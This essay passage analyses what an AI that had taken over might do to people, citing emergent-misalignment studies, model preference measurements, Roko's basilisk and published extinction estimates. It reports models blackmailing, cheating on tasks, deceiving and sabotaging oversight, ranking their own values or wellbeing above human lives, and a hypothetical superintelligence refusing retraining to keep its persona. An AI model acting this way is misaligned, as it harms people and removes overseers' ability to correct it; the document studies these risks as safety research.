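The main objection to treating any of this as malice is that a model can act out a villain without wanting anyone to suffer, just as an actor can play a murderer without wanting anyone dead. The researchers may also have scripted the scenario to prompt this behaviour. A member of Anthropic's alignment-science team told the journalist Gideon Lewis-Kraus, in a remark Willison quotes, that the blackmail exercise was meant to produce results vivid enough to impress policymakers. If a model recognises a dramatic set-up and supplies the expected next scene, its response may reflect the conventions of fiction more than its own goals.

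The usual reply is that a real blackmail message does the same harm even if the model that sent it was only playing a villain. Unlike an actor, the model may have no other self that stays in control and knows when the scene is over. An AI that took over the world while acting out AM would keep people alive and miserable for as long as it stayed in character.

This reply works for a single act but is weaker as a prediction over centuries. A lasting wish to hurt people would persist as circumstances changed, and the AI would give up other things to satisfy it, but a role might end when the situation no longer resembled the story. The personas in these experiments were fairly easy to remove. Wang and colleagues took a GPT-4o model that had become misaligned through training on insecure code and trained it on 120 examples of secure code. Its misalignment score fell to 0.1%, which came from a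 single ambiguous answer. Training on good health advice, which is unrelated to code, lowered the score to 0.5%.

A better test of motive would make cruelty require a sacrifice, as Buckels and colleagues did with their boring task. A researcher could give a misaligned model a choice between earning a reward and hurting someone for no benefit. A malicious answer to a question is much weaker evidence, because the model gives up nothing by writing it. But even a model that chose to hurt someone might be faithfully playing a sadist. If it made that choice in every setting, whatever it had to give up, the distinction between playing a sadist and being one would no longer matter in practice.

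### From language models to a superintelligence

Emergent misalignment weakens Christiano's argument that AIs are unlikely to learn spite because it would gain them nothing in training. The model that learned to write insecure code gained nothing from being hostile to people. If Wang and colleagues are right, training strengthened a villainous persona because that persona was more likely to write insecure code, and its other traits came with it. So an AI could acquire a cruel motive that gave it no advantage in training.

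This doesn't make cruelty the most likely result of ordinary training. Developers don't usually fill their training data with sabotage, and even mild misalignment appeared only when about 25% of the health answers or 75% of the code was bad. Wang and colleagues also studied a more realistic fault by training a model to cheat on real programming tasks. It became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight, but scored zero on their main test of misalignment. That resembles the incidents of 2026, in which models cheated and lied to finish a task. But the toxic persona also became more active in the cheating model, so cheating to finish a task and malice may not be completely separate.

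A superintelligence might have very little in common with today's language models. Byrnes expects it not to rely on imitation, in which case characters learned from fiction would matter much less. If developers build it by extending today's methods, the evidence from current models is more relevant, but their good behaviour would still be a weak guarantee. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), an essay adapted from a document for Anthropic's staff, evhub judges most current models to be pretty well aligned. evhub would probably choose the considered values of Claude 3 Opus over those of a typical person, but remains very worried about future systems.

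A bad persona could also last longer in a more powerful AI. Wang and colleagues could retrain their misaligned model because it had no way to stop them. A superintelligence that had taken over could refuse retraining and build successors that shared its aims. If it had a cruel persona when it took over, that persona might become permanent, even if training on a few hundred good examples would have removed it shortly before.

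## Whether particular people would be spared

An AI that had taken over might treat some people very differently from others, depending on its motives. Its motives would also affect how much a person gained by trying to win its favour beforehand.

### Specimens and goods

An AI with w = 0 would have no reason to prefer its own programmers to a farmer who had never used a computer, or to reward people who had campaigned for AI rights. It might still keep a few people alive for its own purposes, such as research, trade with aliens, or learning things that nobody has written down.

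Suppose it kept 10,000 of the world's 8.3 billion people. A random person's chance of being among them would be

10,000 ÷ 8,300,000,000 = 1/830,000.

A city of 830,000 people would then have one survivor on average. If the AI chose each person independently, a couple's chance of surviving together would be about one in 690 billion.

An AI that wanted human specimens would probably look for variety rather than choose at random, so someone with a rare genetic condition, or one of the last speakers of a language, might have a much better chance than average of being spared. But even a hundred times the average chance would be only one in 8,300, and hardly anyone could improve their odds on purpose, because nobody knows what the AI would want to study. Power-station engineers might outlive most people if the AI still needed them after the takeover, but only until it had robots to do their work.

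Survival might also be unpleasant. The AI would keep research subjects in whatever condition the research required, and it might find a brain scan more convenient than a living person. People it meant to sell might be better off, if the buyer wanted them healthy and sane.

### Nearly everyone or nobody

An AI that cared slightly about people would probably spare nearly all of them or none. To spare even a million, it would have to slow its expansion or leave Earth habitable, and sparing all eight billion would require it to give up little more.

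An example with invented numbers shows why the AI is unlikely to spare only some people. Suppose that keeping Earth habitable takes 1 unit of the AI's resources, and that looking after each billion people takes another 0.1, so sparing all 8.3 billion takes 1.83 units. If the AI would give up 0.2 units for each billion lives, sparing everyone is worth only 1.66 units to it, so it spares nobody. If it would give up 0.3 units, sparing everyone is worth 2.49, so it spares them all. It wouldn't spare just half of humanity in either case, because that would take 1.415 units and be worth at most 1.245.

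There are exceptions. A takeover could kill people unevenly even if the AI wanted to spare as many as possible. For example, someone on a remote island might survive a war that killed everyone near a military base. The AI might also care about humanity as a species rather than individuals, in which case keeping a few thousand people alive could be enough for it. Or it might care only about people it had dealt with, such as its developers or users.

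### Favourites and enemies

A human-like AI could have friends, debts and grudges, so people's chances of being spared might differ greatly. An AI with the social drives that Byrnes describes might protect an engineer who had argued against shutting it down, and track down the colleague who had argued for it. Emails, posts and chat logs would give it information about almost anyone who had used the internet.

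That makes its attention dangerous as well as useful. AM's five captives outlived almost everyone else, but they would have been better off if AM had never noticed them.

Consider someone who will die unless the AI takes an interest in them. Let death count as 0, a good life under the AI as +1 and a life of misery as −10. If p is the probability that the AI's interest is friendly, attracting its attention is worthwhile only when

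p × 1 > (1 − p) × 10,

which means p has to exceed 10/11, or about 91%. The −10 is arbitrary, but anyone who thinks misery under a superintelligence would be much worse than death needs to be very sure of its friendship before seeking it. If the AI treats strangers well anyway, there is even less reason to stand out.

An AI with human-like pride might also turn against a favourite who disappointed it and see them as a traitor, and over centuries a favourite would have many chances to disappoint it. So someone whom a cruel AI had spared would still be in danger and have no way to leave.

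### How language models value different lives

Current language models provide some evidence about whether an AI that learned from human text would have favourites. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) had 23 models choose between pairs of outcomes. One choice was between saving a child from a terminal illness and saving OpenAI's model weights from permanent deletion. The researchers presented each pair in both orders, because a model with no preference often picks the same letter (A or B) every time.

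They then gave each outcome x an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), chosen so that the probability of preferring x to y came as close as possible to

Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Two outcomes with the same average utility give a probability of 50%, and a larger gap brings it closer to 0 or 100%. The larger models were fairly consistent. Fewer than 1% of their choices among three outcomes went in a circle, with A preferred to B, B to C and C to A.

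To compare groups of people, Mazeika and colleagues varied the number of lives, N, and fitted the curve

U(N) = a ln N + b

to each group. They could then work out how many lives in one group had the same utility as one life in another. For GPT-4o, about ten American lives equalled one Japanese life, and about ten Christian lives equalled one atheist life. GPT-4o also ranked its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American.

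A ten-to-one ratio can come from a weak preference between groups if the number of lives has little effect on the model's utility. Suppose a is 0.2 for both groups and every variance is 1. A tenfold difference in numbers then changes utility by only 0.2 × ln 10 ≈ 0.46, and the model would choose one life from the favoured group over one from the other only about 63% of the time. It would also choose ten lives over one from the same group only about 63% of the time, which suggests confusion more than bigotry.

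The curve also gives a reason to doubt that an AI that cared slightly about people would save either nearly everyone or nobody. On a logarithmic scale, going from one survivor to 10,000 adds as much utility as going from 10,000 to 100 million. An AI that valued lives this way might settle for a small population, although it would still keep everyone if looking after each additional person took few enough resources. Extending the curve to billions of people is a guess.

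A blogger writing as Arctotherium repeated the measurements on newer models in 2025. According to *Frontier LLM Race/Sex Exchange Rates*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 valued saving white people from terminal illness an eighth as much as saving black people and an eighteenth as much as saving South Asians. GPT-5 valued white people a twentieth as much as other racial groups, which it treated almost equally. Grok 4 Fast was roughly even-handed across race and sex. Several models valued American immigration officers least, but none treated their deaths as good in themselves. These results correspond to a w in the formula that is smaller for some people than for others, but not negative.

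The wording made a large difference. Claude Haiku 4.5 valued "undocumented immigrants" above every other category of immigrant and "illegal aliens" below nearly all of them. A commenter on *Frontier LLM Race/Sex Exchange Rates* pointed out that these are the same people. A named individual belongs to dozens of categories, so a model like this might value the same woman much more when she is described as a nurse than as a landlord.

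Critics also doubt that the models understood the question. A model asked which outcome it prefers may choose the better piece of news without assuming that the people in the other option will die. When one critic's prompt stated that they would die, GPT-4o's rate for Christian and atheist lives fell from about 6:1 to 1.4:1. Mazeika reported that letting models reason before answering also brought the rates much closer to equality, which matters because a superintelligence would presumably reason before deciding who lives.

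The task a model is doing changes its answers too. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) had five models make similar choices with no context or while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The models ranked outcomes in much the same order each time, with an average correlation of 0.96 between contexts. But the rate at which they traded one outcome for another varied more. For a typical pair of outcomes, the highest rate across contexts was 2.47 times the lowest. The ranking of human lives was among the least stable parts of the results. When writing a school essay, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing a change to an AI's values above preventing a person's death for six of the seven world regions where the person might live. It did so for two regions when writing a video script and for none in the other contexts.

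A shift of 2.5 times wouldn't cancel a preference of ten to one, so context alone doesn't fully explain the bias. But the shift does make it hard to believe that a model has a single set of values. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) found a similar problem with everyday choices among flights, rentals and hotel rooms. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) reports a gap between the preferences models state and how they behave.

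*AI Values Dashboard* (Phan, Mazeika and colleagues, 2026) ranks well-known people in technology, politics and the media by how newer models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, choose between them. The questions include "Who do you care about more?" and one about which person the model trusts to do the right thing. The Center for AI Safety, which runs the dashboard, converts the answers into chess-style ratings, in which a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of being chosen. Because the ratings only compare people with one another, a low rating doesn't show that a model wishes anyone harm.

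The Decoder's *Interactive demo shows AI models have opinions* describes a demonstration in which Grok was, predictably, very fond of Elon Musk, whose company built it. If any named person could count on a superintelligence's favour, it would probably be someone who had controlled its training, but only if the training had worked. For everyone else, the measured preferences are too unstable to predict much.

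### Politeness and letters

Some people say "please" and "thank you" to chatbots partly in case a future AI remembers. Politeness wouldn't change how an indifferent AI treated them, and an AI that cared slightly about people would probably spare the rude ones too. Politeness could help only with an AI that felt gratitude or resentment, and even then one polite person would hardly stand out among hundreds of millions of others. A superintelligence might also feel no more loyalty to today's chatbots than people feel to chimpanzees.

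Others have written to the AI directly. *Message to Any Future AI* (Turchin, 2017) argues that exterminating humanity would not be in the AI's interest. Turchin asks the AI to use the latest version of the message he has authorised or, if he dies, one authorised by a person he won't name, adding that "you could calculate who I mean". *An Appeal to AI Superintelligence* (Miller et al., 2023) makes a longer case, and *Epistle to the Successor* (Chakrabarti, 2025) updates it, aiming for arguments that don't depend on a human point of view. Writers in this tradition have argued that people might be useful later, and that the AI might be in a simulation that tests how it treats them.

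*Dear Paperclip Maximizer, Please Don't Turn Off the Simulation* accepts that nobody can talk such a machine out of wanting paperclips, and argues only that humans are useful to it, for example for spotting its blind spots. This is the right kind of argument for an AI with w = 0, but a superintelligence could judge how useful people are without reading a letter. Even if it agreed, it might need only a few thousand of them, which would be much like keeping the 10,000 specimens discussed earlier.

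A letter is more likely to persuade an AI that is not yet superintelligent, which may be why Turchin wants the AI to read his message early. The letter could also influence an AI through training rather than persuasion, like the stories about well-behaved AIs that Kutasov and colleagues used. But they deliberately trained a model on those stories, whereas a letter on the internet is a tiny part of a model's training data.

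Neither effect would favour the person who wrote the letter. *An Open Letter to the AI* offers a text for people to keep on their phones and computers in case it slightly improves the odds of survival. A reader of *An Appeal to AI Superintelligence* thought a plea from every human who wants to live would be more convincing, and added one: "I don't want to die, AI." An AI would probably already know that people want to live, and since nearly everyone could send the same message, it would give the AI no reason to spare one person over another.

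*Warning Aliens About the Dangerous AI We Might Create* proposes that humanity ask alien civilisations to treat an AI better if it treated its creators well, and promise to do the same in return. This would give even an indifferent AI a reason to treat its creators well, if it expects to meet aliens who received the message and care about it. Any benefit would go to the AI's creators as a group.

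### Roko's basilisk

The best-known argument for trying to win an AI's favour is that it might punish people who didn't help create it. According to Wikipedia's *Roko's basilisk*, a user called Roko suggested on the online forum LessWrong on 23 July 2010 that an otherwise benevolent future AI might do this to people who had known it was possible. The AI could do more good if it existed sooner, and fear of punishment might make people hurry. People who had never heard of the idea would be safe, since a threat can't influence someone who doesn't know about it. Others therefore named the idea after the basilisk, a mythical reptile that kills anyone who meets its gaze.

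Yudkowsky, who founded LessWrong, reacted furiously. IFLScience's *Roko's Basilisk* recounts that he told Roko that thinking about such blackmail in enough detail was the only thing that could give an AI a motive to carry it out. Roko's post disappeared, and Yudkowsky banned discussion of it for several years. *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk* explains that the forum's users generally didn't believe the argument, though the ban may have suggested that they did.

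The simplest reason the threat fails is that by the time the AI exists, people have either helped or not, and punishing them can't change that. The punishment would waste resources, as the AI Alignment Forum's *Roko's Basilisk* points out.

Roko's answer relied on the kind of reasoning behind acausal trade. If people in 2010 could predict that the AI would punish them, its policy would influence them before the AI existed. But they would have to predict its actual policy, and nobody can examine the mind of an AI that hasn't been built. If they only imagine what it might do, their fear leads them to help it just as much whether or not it later punishes anyone, so it gains nothing by punishing them. A person and a future machine also lack the shared information and trust that such a threat needs.

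Even someone who could predict the AI could adopt a policy of never giving in, and the AI would then gain nothing by threatening them. RationalWiki's *Roko's basilisk* quotes Yudkowsky as later saying that on his theory "rational agents ignore blackmail threats". He put the probability of a friendly AI torturing people who hadn't helped it at about zero, and said that if he expected a design to do so, he would build a different one.

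Another AI might instead punish everyone who had helped to build AI. Nobody knows which of the two is more likely, so people can't tell from the threats what they should do.

*Roko's Basilisk May Work on Humans* finds the usual reasons for dismissing the basilisk inconclusive, partly because an argument can influence people whether or not it is sound. Yudkowsky mentioned one person who had terrible nightmares about the argument. *(Why) Does the Basilisk Argument fail?* drops the blackmail and supposes that we already live in a simulation whose creator will punish us for refusing to help. But a simulator could just as easily punish us for agreeing, and there is no evidence for either.

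These objections apply only to an AI that uses punishment to get something. An AI that wanted revenge for its own sake could punish people who had never heard of Roko, because its motive wouldn't depend on whether the threat had influenced them. Helping to build such an AI wouldn't be much protection either. It would choose its targets according to its own grudges, and the first might be the people who had trained and tested it.

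## Estimates of extinction, survival and suffering

In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, put the chance of human extinction within ten years above 10%. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that he was supporting a colleague whose resignation post had over 110 million views.

If Hubinger had only AI takeover in mind, his figure would be the chance of a takeover multiplied by the chance that it kills everyone. One person could reach 10% by thinking that a takeover is 40% likely and has a one in four chance of killing everyone. Another could reach it by thinking that a takeover is just over 10% likely and would almost certainly kill everyone. They would give the same answer in a poll but disagree about whether an AI would spare anyone. The figure also doesn't cover whether survivors would suffer.

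In 2026 Buck Shlegeris, who works with Greenblatt at Redwood Research, put the chance of a takeover within ten years at about 35%. He mostly agrees with Greenblatt that a takeover would have a 25% chance of killing everyone and would kill half of all people on average. Together, these estimates imply about a 9% chance of extinction from such a takeover and about a 17.5% chance that any given person would die from it.

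Most public figures for "p(doom)", the probability of a disaster from AI, don't separate extinction from other outcomes. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) notes that some people mean extinction by "doom" and others mean the collapse of civilisation or loss of control. For example, *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists Christiano at 46% in a passage that begins with extinction risk, though it warns that definitions vary. In his own 2023 breakdown, Christiano gave 46% as the chance that humanity would irreversibly mess up its future within ten years of building powerful AI. He gave 22% to an AI takeover, 20% to most people dying from any cause in that period, and 11% to most people dying because of a takeover. He also asked readers to treat the numbers as very rough, since he might say 33% one day and 66% the next.

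### Greenblatt's arithmetic

In his notes for Redwood Research, Greenblatt estimates that an AI takeover would kill an average of 50% of the people alive at the time. The average covers very different outcomes, so it isn't a forecast that four billion people will die. He defines extinction as every human dying within 300 years because of the takeover. He describes the notes as low-effort and the topic as very speculative.

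| Cause | Chance that it kills everyone | Other deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 15% | About another 14% of people, on average |
| A motive to kill people or alter them | 4% | Another 4% chance of many deaths |
| The takeover itself | 5% | About another 20% of people, on average |

The figure for industry begins with an 85% chance that the AIs have at least a small motive to keep people alive, and a 20% chance that such a motive isn't enough. (Both guesses are Greenblatt's own, not Christiano's.) Multiplying gives

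0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68,

so people would survive the expansion in roughly 70% of takeovers. Greenblatt also sees perhaps a 30% chance that the AIs care much more than this, which lowers the chance of failure from 20% to about 15% and raises the product to 0.72. Some AIs may not want to expand quickly at all. After these adjustments he is left with a 25% chance that industry kills a large fraction of humanity, including the 15% chance that it kills everyone.

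On Greenblatt's numbers, nearly half the danger from industry comes from AIs that have some reason to keep people alive. Before the last adjustment, AIs with no motive to spare anyone account for 15 percentage points of that danger, and AIs that have a motive but are too hurried or too busy competing to act on it account for about 13 (0.85 × 0.15).

His estimate for the takeover itself is the vaguest, since he thinks it could kill most people or almost nobody. A weaker AI would have more reason to kill, because it would have a harder time ensuring victory otherwise. Failed takeover attempts by earlier AIs could also kill many people. But an AI might want human allies for a while.

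The three chances of extinction add up to 24%. Treating them as separate dangers that humanity has to survive in turn gives a slightly lower figure,

1 − (0.85 × 0.96 × 0.95) ≈ 22%,

and Greenblatt rounds to 25%. In the other 75% of cases, he expects about 35% of people to die. The total is

0.25 + (0.75 × 0.35) ≈ 0.51.

The result depends heavily on the 85%. The reader who put the chance that the AI would care even a little at 10% to 15% would get 8% to 12% from the first multiplication, instead of 68%, and would have to conclude that industry probably kills nearly everyone. That reader gave only about 1% to the AI caring because of its training, which is the part developers might influence.

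Greenblatt has also changed his estimates. In a comment under *But why would the AI kill us?*, he first gave a 50% chance that a takeover would kill more than 99% of people, and a two-thirds chance that it would then kill everyone, implying a 33% chance of extinction. He later revised the 50% to about 20%. That is hard to reconcile with a 25% chance of literal extinction, unless he was counting deaths differently.

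### What counts as death

In the comment under Soares's post, people don't count as killed if an AI freezes their brains and revives them later. In the notes for Redwood Research, several outcomes count as death even though somebody goes on living. Greenblatt would record everyone as dead if an AI rewired everyone's brain to approve of it, and he would also count uploaded people as dead if they hate what happens to them afterwards.

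This makes sense for his purpose, since few people would regard either outcome as survival. But it means he counts some suffering as death. An AI with a nearly right goal might keep billions of people in a condition they would have dreaded, and Greenblatt would count this the same way as an AI burning the biosphere for fuel.

Most of these outcomes probably belong under active motives. He puts the chance of many deaths from such motives at 8%, including a 4% chance of extinction. The category also covers threats between AIs, which he thinks would probably lead to something worse than death. If, in all of these cases, an AI altered or mistreated people but kept them alive, the chance of extinction in the ordinary sense would fall from 24% to 20%, while the chance of mass suffering would rise by up to eight percentage points. A change that barely affects the extinction estimate could therefore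 account for most of a suffering estimate.

The people Greenblatt counts as survivors aren't necessarily well off. He says in a footnote that people might meet a fate as bad as death or worse.

### Why Christiano says 50% and Soares says more

Christiano gives a similar estimate. He told Soares that a takeover was reasonably likely to involve billions of deaths, but "more like a 50% than a 99%" chance. His 2023 breakdown also implies 50%, because 11% is half of 22%. The 11% covers only the first ten years after powerful AI, so his full figure might be slightly higher. Billions of deaths need not mean extinction, so the 50% is closer to Greenblatt's average death toll than to his 25%.

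Christiano thinks war between AIs is the most likely cause. He then lists weak AIs that kill or threaten people to win, and AIs with awkward preferences, such as wanting to turn Earth in particular into a data centre or simply disliking humans. The paperclip maximiser is an example of his fourth cause, an AI that doesn't care about people at all and kills them for their resources, which he says is possible but less likely than the other three.

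Soares replied that he doesn't expect long fights over resources, because he thinks a single AI could gain a decisive lead and end them quickly. If he is right, the largest part of Christiano's 50% estimate mostly disappears, and death becomes less likely if the winning AI cares slightly about people. Soares doesn't think it would care in a way that helped us, so he thinks a quick victory would only let an indifferent AI get its way sooner.

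Soares and Yudkowsky are nearly certain that everyone would die, and *The AI Risk Spectrum* puts Yudkowsky's estimate above 95%. That figure covers every step from building the AI to everyone's death, so the chance of death given a takeover must be at least as high. It leaves less than 5% for all the ways people might survive combined, including a little kindness from the AI, sales to aliens and rewards from other worlds. Yet Soares takes both kindness and sales to aliens seriously. He told Christiano that he wasn't claiming to be highly confident that humanity won't get a small future in an alien zoo or on an asteroid turned into a computer.

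These statements are consistent only because Soares counts nearly all such futures as death. He says he sees no plausible way for humanity to continue without going through something he would squarely call death. Part of the gap between 50% and 95% is therefore a disagreement about whether a copy or an altered descendant is the same person. The rest is about whether an AI would leave ordinary people alone. Soares is nearly certain it would not, which seems too strong for the arguments he has offered.

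Shulman objects that the difference matters to the public, since most people care more about whether they and their families will be killed than about who controls distant galaxies. Soares suspects they would change their minds on reflection. Christiano and Greenblatt say the exact probability hardly affects what they would do about AI, because a 10% chance of billions of deaths is already unacceptable.

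### Few deaths or nearly everyone

John Clark Levin, who replied to Greenblatt in 2026, thinks the death toll would almost certainly be either very low or close to total. He gives a 29% chance that everyone dies or that only a tiny fraction of humanity survives in something like a zoo, an 8% chance that superintelligence kills between 1% and 99% of people, and a 63% chance that it kills fewer than 1%. These percentages include futures with no takeover, so the 29% isn't directly comparable to Greenblatt's 25%.

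Levin's main reason is that humanity would fight back desperately if the oceans were about to boil, and the AI would either lose or exterminate its opponents. He also argues that societies hold up well until their defences fail, after which deaths rise suddenly, as they do in a pandemic when hospitals are full and factories have shut down. He compares this to airliner accidents, most of which kill nobody. About half of those that kill anyone kill everyone on board, because few combinations of speed and angle kill only half the passengers.

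The argument about resistance works well for an AI still struggling for control. It is weaker for one that has already won, because even desperate people give it no reason to exterminate them if they can't threaten it. An AI that cared slightly about people could also move them into shelters before the heat became dangerous. The airliner comparison suggests why the middle outcomes may be rare, but it is little help in predicting which extreme to expect, because a plane has no preference about what happens to its passengers.

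Levin calculates that his numbers imply an average death toll of about 89% given a takeover. If half of humanity dies in the middle cases, that matches

(29 + 8 × 0.5) ÷ (29 + 8) ≈ 0.89.

But this calculation counts every future with few deaths as one without a takeover, so it leaves out AIs that take control without killing many people, which Greenblatt thinks might well happen. If ten of Levin's 63 percentage points covered takeovers of this kind, the average would fall to 33/47, or about 70%. Levin's 89% is therefore weaker evidence against Greenblatt than it appears.

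### Polls and surveys

Most large surveys treat extinction and loss of power as one outcome, so they don't show how likely people think each one is. In 2023, 1,321 AI researchers gave a probability for AI causing "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) used nearly the same question before an event at Harvard and found a median between 40% and 60%, which was probably high because worried people were more likely to attend. Leaders and researchers at a private meeting on existential risk gave a median of 25% for either outcome before 2100. One of them put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment.

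For *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) put the researchers' question to 241 language models. Nine in ten models answered between 3.5% and 15.8%, a far narrower range than the researchers' 0% to 70%. In 18% of their explanations, the models referred to surveys, experts or forecasters. Kauk thinks they are probably repeating what people have written, so their agreement isn't evidence that the estimates are accurate.

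*Quick polls on AGI doom*, which ran on the Effective Altruism Forum from December 2025, did separate the outcomes. It asked how likely each was given artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people across most kinds of work. The median estimates were 15% for mass loss of life and 15% for humanity losing power without mass loss of life. About 80% of those who answered a question about definitions didn't count disempowerment as doom. Adding the medians isn't strictly legitimate, but it gives a 30% chance that AIs take power, with mass death in half of those cases. That agrees with Christiano, though no more than 12 people answered either question.

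| Who answered | Outcome | Median |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or disempowerment | 5% |
| Language models, 2026 | Extinction or disempowerment | 10% |
| Existential-risk meeting, 2026 | Extinction or disempowerment by 2100 | 25% |
| Harvard audience | Extinction or disempowerment | 40–60% |
| Forum poll, 2025 | Mass loss of life, given AGI | 15% |
| AI experts in a forecasting tournament | Extinction by 2100 | 3% |
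| Superforecasters in the same tournament | Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% |

The tournament, whose results appeared in 2023, defined extinction as a population below 5,000. Superforecasters are people with unusually good prediction records, though they have since underestimated the speed of AI progress. They gave a 2.13% chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, and the AI experts gave 12%. Both groups thought AI was four to six times as likely to kill that many people as to cause extinction. These estimates support treating mass death and extinction separately, but they don't show what either group expected after a takeover.

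### How thin the numbers for suffering are

Geoffrey Hinton, who has estimated a 10% to 20% chance of extinction, told CNN that anyone who gives such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess". People have made far fewer guesses about suffering. *Quick polls on AGI doom* included a "suffering catastrophe" among the outcomes that might count as doom, but had no question about its probability. *How likely are “s-risks” (large-scale suffering outcomes) from unaligned AI* is a post by someone who knew of the Center on Long-Term Risk's work but was still looking for any published attempt at rough odds.

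Sotala and Gloor argue that s-risks are comparable to extinction in both probability and severity. They give no percentage, and they include suffering that a superintelligence might prevent as well as suffering it might cause, so we can't infer from their claim how often survivors of a takeover would be miserable.

Their paper also has a category closer to that question, the "net suffering outcome", in which more people at some point in time have mostly unhappy lives than mostly happy ones. AM's world qualifies, although it isn't an s-risk. An s-risk can also occur without a net suffering outcome, because in a large enough population an unhappy minority could suffer astronomically while most people were content. So an estimate for one category could be badly wrong for the other.

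Christiano doubts that misaligned AI causes most s-risk, and isn't even sure that it makes s-risk more likely. People who kept control of AI could also cause vast suffering, through cruelty or neglect. His doubts are about where the risk comes from, so they are compatible with a fairly high chance of suffering after an AI takeover.

Brian Tomasik has given one of the few explicit estimates. Vinding's *Thoughts on AI pause* reports that Tomasik puts a 52% probability on human-controlled AGI causing less suffering, in expectation, than uncontrolled AGI. That is close to even, and it doesn't measure how bad either future would be. Tomasik's made-up scores for the two futures leaned slightly the other way, which is another reason not to read much into the small margin over 50%.

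Some estimates of survival don't include outcomes where people survive in misery. One researcher who replied to Christiano in 2023 expected many humans to live "pretty reasonable lives" in about half of takeovers, and treated the rest as cases where everyone dies. Wei Dai worried that readers would understand Christiano's 50% in the same way, as an even chance of death or a small utopia. He thought a typical person would be less alarmed by the number than they should be. Christiano answered that he had mentioned the loss of control over the future, and that he didn't see a close connection between misaligned AI and much worse outcomes.

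Another online commenter expects most suffering outcomes to be mild dystopias and considers the chance of a literal hell negligible, because it would require developers to almost completely succeed at alignment, use a design vulnerable to a reversed sign, and then have the sign reversed. This is a good argument that accidental sign errors would not be a common cause of extreme suffering, but it doesn't cover spite that an AI learned in training or threats from a rival.

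### An illustrative calculation

To see how the estimates depend on motives, suppose a takeover has already happened and the AI has one of three designs. The numbers below are invented and cover only people alive at the time, not any new minds the AI creates.

| Design | People who die | People who live tolerably | People who live in misery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent | 98% | 1% | 1% |
| Slightly caring | 40% | 56% | 4% |
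| Cruel | 40% | 10% | 50% |

The slightly caring AI kills many people because it might have to fight for control or race against others. The cruel AI also kills many, because revenge may end in the victim's death. The next table shows the average result for four sets of beliefs about how likely each design is.

| Indifferent / slightly caring / cruel | Die | Live tolerably | Live in misery |
|---|---|---|---|
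| 90% / 9% / 1% | 92% | 6% | 2% |
| 50% / 49% / 1% | 69% | 28% | 3% |
| 15% / 80% / 5% | 49% | 45% | 6% |
| 15% / 70% / 15% | 49% | 41% | 10% |

The first row is close to Soares's view, and the third resembles Greenblatt's and Christiano's. The third has just over half as many deaths as the first but three times the suffering. The last two rows have the same death toll because the cruel AI and the slightly caring one are equally deadly in these invented figures. Two researchers could therefore give the same estimates for extinction and mass death while one expected much more suffering than the other.

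Which row is better for people depends on how bad a life of misery is. If death counts as 0 and a tolerable life as +1, the third row is better than the first as long as a life of misery is no worse than about −10. If misery is worse than that, the first row is better, even though its almost certainly indifferent AI would kill nearly everyone.
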